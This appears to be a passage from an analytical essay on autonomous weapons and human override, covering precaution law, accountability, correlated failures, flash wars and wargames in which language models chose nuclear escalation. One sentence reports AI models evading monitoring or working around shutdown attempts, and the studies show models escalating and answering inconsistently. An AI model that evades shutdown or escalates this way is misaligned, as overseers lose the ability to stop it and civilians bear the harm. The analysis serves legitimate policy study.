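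One reply is that armies have always used weapons they cannot call back. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, and few people think this makes artillery unlawful. The Tomahawk cruise missiles that US ships fired in the 1991 Gulf War are a better example, because they could fly for an hour or more towards a fixed target and nobody could redirect them.

According to the ICRC, the user of an ordinary weapon chooses a specific target at a specific time and place, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon will probably not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The Tomahawk's planners could study one building for weeks, but the people who send the hypothetical desert drone must judge missile launchers that nobody has found yet. This answer is persuasive, but it changes the objection to the drone. The main problem is that nobody has judged the particular target,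 and a recall link is one way to make up for that.

Supporters also reply that people can meet the duty through planning. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four definitions of meaningful human control that organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017, three of which require the ability to intervene. DiNapoli thinks this requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do, and proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, by taking part in its operation or by supervising it. Less control at one stage calls for more at another. In DiNapoli's analogy, a father can rely on telling his own four-year-old to stop at a road, because he has taught the child for years, but he may need to take the hand of a neighbour's child.

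The analogy works for dangers the father has prepared the child for, but Article 57(2)(b) deals with information that arrives after planning ends, such as a report that a road closure is sending buses through the drone's search area. Good planning makes such surprises rarer but can't rule them out.

Older treaties give some support to both sides. In 1907, states agreed that drifting contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Neither treaty requires a recall link. But in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel landmines because they decided that fences, monitoring and time limits had not made them safe enough.

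A broader reply is that the law mostly governs how people use weapons. Schmitt (2013), answering a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban, argued that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright, but would prohibit only unlawful uses of the others. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise holds that the core of distinction regulates uses of weapons. Customary law does ban weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, but a missing override does not by itself put a weapon in that class. For example, using the desert drone could be lawful over an empty salt flat but unlawful over a road that families use.

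### The duty to choose a weapon that someone can stop

Even if the duty to cancel covers only what is feasible, the rule on choosing weapons largely prevents an army from escaping that duty by buying weapons that make cancelling impossible. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a commander could feasibly use a weapon that people can stop, and this would reduce civilian harm, the law may require that choice. The same reasoning applies when only one of two autonomous weapons allows rapid intervention.

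This seems to be the strongest legal case for an override. It doesn't ban every weapon without one, but it requires commanders to compare the weapons they have while there is still time to decide.

The comparison can favour a weapon that nobody can stop. Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces a congressional summary of a 2018 US paper, which argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a missile with no abort link, and the only alternative is a less accurate missile with one, the duty to minimise civilian harm may require using the first. An army that relies on this argument needs test results for both weapons.

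### Twenty seconds and four hours

The captain's interceptor, which has no receiver, hits about twenty seconds after launch, while the desert drone, which has no radio, searches for four hours. The longer the flight, the more the facts can change. If there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that civilians will enter the danger area, the chance is about 1 in 9,000 over twenty seconds, nearly 8 per cent over four hours and more than 21 per cent over twelve hours.

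It is therefore hard to call the interceptor's lack of a receiver unlawful. Very little new information can arrive in twenty seconds, and the captain would have almost no time to act on it. Her legal duties come mainly before launch. Asking air traffic control about a single unidentified track is probably a feasible precaution if she has seven minutes, but probably not if forty drones arrive together. A commander who orders automatic fire without checking the day's medical flights may have broken the law before the radar detects anything.

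The desert drone takes off at six in the morning, when the search area is empty. At half past seven, an aid agency reports that families will cross it in lorries carrying long water tanks, which the software might mistake for missile launchers. If the drone had a link, the commander would have to suspend the attack or confine it to an area the families will not enter. Without a link, the commander can do nothing by then, and the legal question is about the decision at six o'clock to send a weapon that nobody could stop for four hours.

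The answer depends on what the commander could have foreseen and what they would have given up by choosing an alternative. Perhaps the commander could have sent the drone for thirty minutes, or given it a smaller area. There is also less reason to leave out the radio if the drone only listens for an authenticated stop command, because an enemy can trace a transmitter but a receiver gives away very little. If the enemy jams the command, the drone can carry on as it would have without a receiver. The aid agency's call would give the commander enough information to send the command, even without a view from the drone.

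A receiver still adds cost, and the enemy might learn to forge the command. Those are legitimate military considerations, but a commander would need to show that they outweigh the benefit to civilians. That would be fairly easy over a salt flat, where there are few civilians to protect, and much harder near a road.

### What counts as one attack?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and most precautions apply to an "attack". An attack with an ordinary missile usually has a clear start and target. With the desert drone, the attack could be the whole flight or each separate strike, and could start at take-off or when the drone picks a target.

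| What counts as an attack | When people must be ready to cancel | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole flight | From take-off until the flight ends | The gain from some strikes might seem to justify excessive harm in another |
| Each strike, starting when the drone picks a target | In the last seconds | Somebody should check the target at that moment, but nobody can |
| Each strike, starting when a person activates the drone | From take-off until the strike | The commander must judge targets that nobody has found |

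The ICRC takes the last view and acknowledges that others disagree. It points out that people can make the required legal judgments only before activation, since the weapon needs no human after that. It also cites the convention's rules on mines, which impose several duties from the moment someone lays a mine. On this view, users must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

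Oddly, this means that if the drone finds six launchers, it has carried out six attacks that all began at take-off, and if it finds none, there was no attack at all. But the view does make sense of the duty to cancel. When the captain switches on automatic fire at nine o'clock and learns about the ambulance plane at half past, any strike on the plane has legally already begun, so she must do what she can to stop it. If an attack began only when the software chose the plane, an officer could argue that at half past nine there was nothing yet to cancel. The officer would still owe civilians "constant care", a general duty that covers military operations as well as attacks.

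The choice also affects proportionality. Suppose five of the six launchers are in empty desert and the last is beside a clinic with twenty patients. Destroying all six might justify a risk to the clinic that destroying one would not. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for linked strikes, such as several drones attacking radars in one operation against an air-defence system, but insists that the attack have definite limits and that unrelated strikes be judged separately. Otherwise, a commander could make almost any strike look proportionate by letting the drone fly for longer.

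An override would let the commander avoid some of this guesswork. With a link and good imagery, someone could check the launcher beside the clinic when the drone finds it. Without them, the commander has to decide at take-off how the drone should treat any launcher near a building.

### What weapons reviewers should ask

Article 36 of the protocol requires member states to determine whether the law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". According to DiNapoli, the United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

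Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so they could approve the desert drone on conditions, such as only for short flights over empty areas. The ICRC thinks reviewers could not approve a weapon whose behaviour they cannot understand and predict, because using it would be like firing blind. It thinks weapons that keep learning after activation would probably fail this test. An override might not solve the problem, because an operator who can't tell what the weapon will do next may not know when to stop it.

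An override can also give reviewers false confidence. Suppose lawyers approve the captain's battery for use near a city because she can veto each shot. They need to know how often officers in tests recognised a civilian plane within twenty seconds, and what the battery does when an enemy jams the link. Without that evidence, the approval relies on a safeguard that may not work. The ICRC also argues that states must repeat the review when a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, so a software update could invalidate an earlier approval.

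Much decision-support software gets no such review. DiNapoli describes three US systems from a 2020 demonstration. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus used it to find threats and produce target coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched those targets with weapons. The Army lawyer Michael Meier pointed out that none of them was a weapon system. A wrong label could pass through all three and reach a gun without any weapons reviewer having examined the software. The United States accepts no international duty to review new "means and methods" of warfare, so this gap is unlikely to close unless policy changes.

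### Who answers for a wrong strike?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that they could not predict all its choices, the officer who sent it did not choose this target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that if no one can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, using the weapon is unethical. Philosophers call this problem the *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias had applied to learning machines in 2004.

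According to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, programmers can't foresee how learning software will develop, commanders don't understand how it reaches its results, and manufacturers may know little about the operation, so each has a partial excuse.

Critics reply that people made all the choices that matter. DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends a drone to kill a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be at fault. If the drone could never tell the colours apart and nobody told the commander, the people who ran the training may be to blame.

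The example shows that investigators would have places to look. However, DiNapoli assumes that people had meaningful control, and Sparrow is worried about weapons that people do not meaningfully control. The law has a better answer to Sparrow's case, because an officer who launches a weapon without being able to predict its effects may, by that act alone, be carrying out an indiscriminate attack. The case against the officer is stronger when the weapon is less predictable.

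A careful commander whose well-tested weapon makes a rare mistake may have committed no crime, because war crimes generally require intent. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not negligence. The same problem arises without AI. US investigators found, for example, that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had not been negligent. Bell (2025), in a paper for the US Army War College, finds similar accountability problems in unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and drone strikes on people whose identities the attackers did not know. Autonomous weapons did not create this accountability gap, but they may widen it by spreading the decisions among more people.

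A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty, whether the mistake began with an officer or with software. In practice, families often depend on what the state is willing to admit or pay. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

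*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A battery is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply when the software simply makes a mistake. It could apply if a crew knowingly let the battery fire on medical planes and their colonel did nothing. A commander who orders the battery into automatic mode is instead responsible for that order.

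*Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control. The doctrine is appealing because it turns on questions a court can answer, namely what commanders knew, what power they had, and how they used it. Under this test, an override would be one of several reasonable measures, and a commander who left it out would need to show that the other measures were sufficient.

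### A veto that mainly assigns blame

An override can give an army someone to blame without giving that person any real control. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that people play in automated decisions, DiNapoli reports. These include a corrective role, in which a person catches errors, and an accountability role, in which a person is there so that others can assign liability or censure. If the captain has only a red symbol and twenty seconds, she can correct very little, but she can still be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

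DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. Steering control had moved to another station on the bridge without the crew realising. The Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure. It charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. It also charged a chief petty officer responsible for training on the navigation system.

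The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. According to a news report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The system did not use AI, and the crew did make errors, but the case shows how easily an inquiry can focus on the people nearest the accident when others had years to prevent it.

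The law gives operators some protection. An officer who had no practical way to stop an attack has not broken the duty to cancel it, even if she held a formal veto, at least under Rule 19 and Britain's reading of the treaty. The veto may worsen the legal position of her superiors, because they put a weapon into use with a safeguard they knew, or should have known, would fail.

But the legal test does not always determine whether operators are disciplined or lose their reputations, as the proposed reprimand after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown showed. Armies could address this by recording, before a system enters service, which mistakes its operators can realistically catch. If tests show that the captain cannot tell a small plane from a drone in twenty seconds, the record should protect her from blame later and make this limit clear to whoever approves the battery.

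### When must an operator override, and when might it be a fault?

The captain must stop a shot if she has the authority and means to do so and it has become apparent that the shot would be unlawful. The call from air traffic control clearly meets that test. A vague feeling that something is wrong probably does not, though she may be obliged to check if she has time.

The law is harder to apply when the status of a person or object is in doubt. The protocol then presumes that people are civilians and that objects normally used by civilians are not military, but an unidentified dot on a radar screen doesn't clearly fit either presumption. The Pentagon revised its manual in 2023 to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. A label that reads "hostile, 94 per cent" is such information, so the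 presumption may give the ambulance plane little protection unless the captain has some reason to distrust the label, such as a flight plan that matches the track.

She can't escape the duty by avoiding such information. If she silences the line to air traffic control so that nothing can "become apparent", she has failed to take constant care.

Courts should judge an operator who overrides an AI on what she could reasonably have known at the time. This standard goes back to a US military tribunal at Nuremberg, which in 1948 ruled on the destruction General Lothar Rendulic had ordered in northern Norway. He expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the situation, as it appeared to him, could justify the decision even though he was wrong. The same standard should apply to an operator who cancels an attack on a real drone because it looked like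 a plane.

An operator may also have to delay an attack that is otherwise lawful. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they reach a quieter street, then fires and kills several civilians. If it had waited one more block, it would have killed none. DiNapoli treats the strike as lawful and uses it to argue that war needs human mercy as well as legal rules. But the strike may have been unlawful. If waiting another block would not have let the fighters escape, it was a feasible precaution that the law already required, and a supervisor who could see the empty street ahead should have delayed the strike.

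Wrongly stopping an attack rarely violates the law of war, because that law doesn't oblige anyone to attack, but it could violate other duties. States must protect civilians under their control as far as feasible, and officers must obey lawful orders. If the captain blocks every shot without looking at the tracks and a drone hits the depot, a court martial could reasonably find neglect of duty.

The legal risk is greater when an override leads to more force. An officer who changes a label from "civilian" to "hostile" has decided to attack and must do everything feasible to verify the target. The crew of the *Vincennes* failed to do this before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An operator who steers a drone away from a bus also chooses where it goes next. If there is time to choose between an empty field and a farmhouse, the law requires the field.

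## What extra dangers arise when no one can stop the system?

A weapon can hit the wrong target whether or not anyone can stop it. The captain's air-defence battery may misidentify an ambulance plane as a drone, and the hypothetical desert drone may misidentify a water lorry as a missile launcher. An override may come too late for the first victim, but it can stop the weapon from repeating the error. Without one, the weapon may continue until it runs out of targets, ammunition or fuel.

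### From five wrong strikes to two hundred

When several weapons share a fault, a simple product gives the expected damage:

wrong engagements = weapons sharing the fault × errors per weapon per hour × hours until they stop

Suppose an air force sends out 50 drones on a four-hour mission, and a shared fault makes each one attack wrong vehicles at a rate of one an hour. If operators stop the drones by radio after six minutes, the drones will have made 50 × 1 × 0.1, or 5, wrong strikes. Without a radio link, they will keep flying until the mission ends and make 200 wrong strikes.

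The drones have the same error rate with or without a link. Those without a link would need an error rate one-fortieth as high to do no more harm than those with one. Halving their error rate would still leave 100 wrong strikes.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do while failing, before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the weapon's warhead, speed, range and ammunition, and on the delay before anyone can act. Scharre (2018) also warns of a "runaway gun", a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger.

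Ammunition limits the total number of wrong strikes. A Harpy destroys itself when it dives on a radar, so 50 faulty Harpies can make at most 50 wrong strikes. The desert drones could make 200 wrong strikes only if each carried at least four missiles.

Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew launching it already suspects is there, while a Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more time to find something it shouldn't attack. A reusable drone with several missiles would be more dangerous still, because it might stay up for 8 to 24 hours, by Scharre's estimate.

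Stopping the drones may take longer than six minutes even with a working link, because people have to understand a failure before they can correct it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Scharre recounts, operators with the controls in front of them took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. If the drones' operators took two hours and twenty minutes, the drones would make about 117 wrong strikes. In laboratory tests, some advanced AI models have evaded monitoring or worked around attempts to shut them down, so a stop command that the model itself has to carry out may fail.

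### Why copies fail together

Weapons that run the same program share its flaws. Suppose 50 drones each have a 2 per cent chance of being faulty on a given mission. The average is one faulty drone per mission whether the faults are independent or shared, but a shared fault affects all 50 drones at once.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty drones per mission | 1 | 1 |
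| Chance that at least one is faulty | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that all 50 are faulty | Practically zero | 2% |

If the drones' faults were independent, commanders would see small failures on most missions and learn to expect them. A shared fault would give them a 67 per cent chance of flying 20 missions without a failure, so they might reasonably conclude that the drones don't need an override, and then lose control of all 50 at once.

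Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That is mostly right, but people who share training and information can also fail together, as Patriot crews did in 2003 when several mistook the same jet for a missile.

A shared flaw does no harm until something triggers it. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line. The engineers knew the date line existed, but their tests had not shown how crossing it would affect the software. In war, an enemy may trigger the flaw. If a decoy fools one drone in a group of 50, it will probably fool the other 49.

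One event can also disable a system and its backup. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators. A weapon has a similar weakness if jamming can both disrupt its navigation and block its stop command, because the operator then loses the override just when it is needed.

### Why testing misses some faults

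Testers cannot try every situation a weapon might meet. Suppose 20 conditions, such as dust, the angle of the sun and the paint on a lorry, affect what the desert drone sees, and each has ten settings. Running all 10²⁰ combinations in a simulator, at a million per second, would take about three million years. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which wrote in 2015 that there are "simply too many possible states" to test each one.

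If a weapon makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, they therefore need about 30,000 trials without an error. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and a competent enemy will look for conditions the trials didn't cover.

Inspecting the software also has limits. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing has in some cases reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones matter.

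A neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, learns from examples, so engineers can't check it by reading its rules. In a 2015 study that Scharre describes, researchers produced images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, and networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Networks have improved a great deal since then, but the result still matters for overrides because a person could catch such a mistake at a glance, while the confidence score would give no warning.

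Scharre also relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that one failure quickly causes the next. A commander cannot use the theory to predict how often accidents will happen, and some complex systems, such as airliners, are very safe. But the theory does explain why adding safety devices may not help if they fail together. Slack, meaning time for somebody to notice a problem and improvise, does help, but a weapon that nobody can stop has none once it is under way.

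### How two automated forces could start a battle

Escalation is accidental when it starts with something nobody meant to do, and inadvertent when someone acts deliberately without realising how strongly the other side will respond. Automated forces could cause either kind within seconds.

Suppose two rival navies send uncrewed boats to patrol a disputed reef. Both navies program their boats to return fire and to help any friendly boat under attack. One boat mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. Its target fires back, and nearby boats on both sides join in. If the number of boats fighting doubles every five seconds, two boats become 64 in 25 seconds, before anyone ashore has time to intervene.

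The first shot was an error, but every boat followed its rules after that, so neither navy could have found the danger by testing only its own boats. Rivals are also unlikely to show each other their software. An override on one side might not end the battle, because an admiral who stops first may lose the whole flotilla if the other side keeps firing.

Writers who fear a "flash war" of this kind often compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. US regulators first blamed an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of several hours and set off other trading programs. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market. As Scharre notes, the causes are still disputed, but most analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

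Regulators responded to the 2010 flash crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can stop both sides. No one can undo the damage either, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades of 2010.

The comparison has limits. Share orders cross the world in milliseconds, but boats have to be within range to shoot, so a flash war is most plausible where automated forces already face each other. Leaders could also treat the loss of 64 empty boats as an accident and not escalate. The more serious danger is that the boats' rules also allow them to fire on crewed ships.

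### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, published a wargame in 2020 that explored whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if people let machines decide at machine speed. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020), the researcher Yuna Wong describes a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems.

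They had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would much care. Instead, the machines escalated the fighting in ways the players did not expect and could not manage, until people died. Wong says the game was different after those deaths.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which means a player might loosen human control even without needing the extra speed. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

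RAND called its report exploratory and asked for more games with other scenarios. The game was set in the future, so it did not test how working weapons behave. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, notes that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. RAND's game is therefore good evidence that such escalation is conceivable, but it provides almost no information about how likely it is.

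Other games have given different results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 in which experienced players' own decisions remained central. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI team and a human team each led the United States through a crisis over Taiwan. China invaded when it faced the AI team, which was more cautious, and backed down against the human team, which was more aggressive early on. One game with each team can't show that aggression works, but the result is a reminder that restraint carries risks too.

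### Language models in nuclear crises

A later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

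Depending on the model, leaders used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a test without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

Payne also built accidents into the game, which resemble orders that nobody can take back. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent saw the action without knowing it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen severe nuclear options on its own. In one case, it ordered what it called a "controlled" set of strikes on military targets, and the accident turned them into a full nuclear attack.

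Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, but that figure depends on the odds Payne set, so it doesn't measure how often real systems would fail. The models were also playing characters in a contest with a winner, and no human could step in. War on the Rocks argues that wargame data is fundamentally human data, because players bring their careers, cultures and attitudes to risk. By that standard, Payne's games are better evidence about the models than about how governments would behave.

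*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats. The model that recommended actual use most often did so in 1.9 per cent of answers.

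That is far below Payne's rates, probably because the two studies were designed differently. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's models faced a rival over many turns and could lose. An official who read only one of these studies could easily become too relaxed or too alarmed.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for human override may be that the answers were inconsistent. Across five runs that differed only in the order of the options, the answer stayed the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An adviser who asks once may therefore get a recommendation that the same model would not repeat. If there is time, asking several times would expose the disagreement.

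Earlier studies had similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models*, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, tested five models. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

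### Nuclear weapons as the limiting case

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so any override has to happen before then. Test missiles carry charges that destroy them if they go off course, but operational missiles do not, partly because an enemy who learned the destruct code could disable them.

The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes a 2018 exercise at Harvard in which a software crash handed the American team's forces to an AI player. The AI prepared to launch the whole US nuclear arsenal, with a countdown of about 50 seconds. A member of the exercise staff cancelled the launches one by one and finished with about five seconds left. The exercise was a game, and real launch procedures are very different.

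Real leaders would have longer, but still less than half an hour. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI in early-warning systems could recognise an attack faster and give leaders more time to decide, but could also add risk. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save time here. They point out that an officer cannot tell from a good average record whether today's alarm is real, and that the system may make errors no person would make.

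Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it checks for a launch once a minute and wrongly reports one in every million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack were one in a thousand each year, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. A real attack is more likely in a severe crisis, but people are also most likely to believe a false alarm then.

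AI developers also have no data from a nuclear war to train these systems on. James Johnson argues in an article for CSIS that the systems would have to rely on simulations of how an enemy might behave.

### What Petrov did

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction instead. Scharre writes that the system's satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

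Petrov corrected a false attack warning before it reached the people who could order a launch, so he never had to stop one that was under way. Correcting the error at that stage is the earliest and most effective kind of override. Nobody knows what those people would have done if he had reported an attack.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits Petrov's instinct, rather than formal protocol, for his judgment that the missile warning was false, and says it is unclear whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. A programmer could have written a rule to distrust any warning of only five missiles, but would have had to anticipate that case. Petrov could also have been wrong, since an enemy might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. His case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not how often people do.

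### Perimeter and the appeal of tied hands

The Soviet Union then built a system that came closer to removing people from the decision. Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. In the usual account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

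Accounts differ on how much choice those officers had. Some Western writers described a "dead hand" that could launch by itself. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, said people remained part of it. The journalist David Hoffman wrote that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't confirm how it works today.

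Yarynich saw a safety benefit in Perimeter. Leaders who were sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. This is a serious argument, because those leaders could wait for better evidence. But a single disaster might cut the communication links and look like an attack, leaving a handful of isolated officers to judge whether one had happened.

Automation may also appeal to leaders who want to make threats. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested such threats in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public. According to Payne's summary, they found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. An opponent can't hope that a machine will back down, as a president might. The surveys measure beliefs about threats in an imagined crisis, not how governments respond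 to a real one. Still, they suggest why a state might deliberately remove an override. That would be dangerous because no one could then stop the machine from acting on a false alarm.

Russia's Status-6, an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, would need some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult (RAND, 2020). At the speed RAND gives, perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, it would take 60 hours to travel 6,000 kilometres. A war could end in that time, and the drone might not receive the order to turn back.

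### Promises and rules on nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said so together. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some form of this commitment.

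These promises matter, but they are not legally binding, and no inspector can check what software another country has put in its command systems. They also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could make that decision personally after AI has reported an attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible responses. If the report is a false alarm, human control may consist of only a few minutes to review wrong information.

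According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command. A senior official answered that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

Congress has considered a firmer rule. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. It is unclear whether this one survived the negotiations over the final bill in December.

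Even if it did, software could still help choose the missiles' targets, provided a person gave the order to launch, because the committee left out Senator Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

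## Why would a military give up the override, and what controls would remain?

Some officers and scholars who know these dangers still want weapons that humans cannot override, or at least want armies to rely less on a last-second veto. They argue that an override can make a weapon slower, easier to jam or less accurate, and that enemies may not use one. Without an override, people would have to control the weapon beforehand, mainly by limiting where, when and what it may attack.

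### Attacks too fast for people

The argument for giving up the override is hard to rebut for a ship's last defence against a fast missile, because a sailor has no time to check whether the software is right. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, notes that armed forces accept automatic defences despite several well-known accidents that killed civilians and friendly forces. Deveraux expects analysts to make the same argument for offensive weapons as battles speed up.

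A warning that short justifies giving up the veto over individual shots, but not the crew's choice of when to switch automatic fire on and off. The argument is also weaker for most offensive weapons. If an officer takes 15 seconds to approve a strike and the drone then flies for ten minutes, removing the officer shortens the attack by about 2 per cent. If the whole attack, including approval, takes 30 seconds, removing the officer halves the time.

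### Places no signal can reach

Suppose enemy radars guard a strip of territory 100 kilometres deep, and jammers block every radio link into it. A commander may have to choose between sending a weapon that operators can't contact, sending pilots over the radars, and leaving the radars alone. Jamming has already pushed Ukraine towards drones that finish an attack by themselves.

The United States has built such weapons but hesitated to use them. In the 1980s, the Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, switch on its radar and search for the ship by itself. According to Deveraux, the Navy never fired one at an enemy. Later, the Air Force and Army developed a small flying munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, to search an area for vehicles. It passed its tests but never entered service. Robert Work, a former deputy defence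 secretary, wrote that officials feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially as the search area or flight time grew.

Deveraux thinks AI and cheap drones have changed the balance. Cheap drones do remove one old objection, that commanders would not risk wasting an expensive missile on an empty sea. But they don't make a weapon less likely to hit the wrong vehicle. That fear kept the submunition out of service, and testing still has to address it.

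### Operators who make a good system worse

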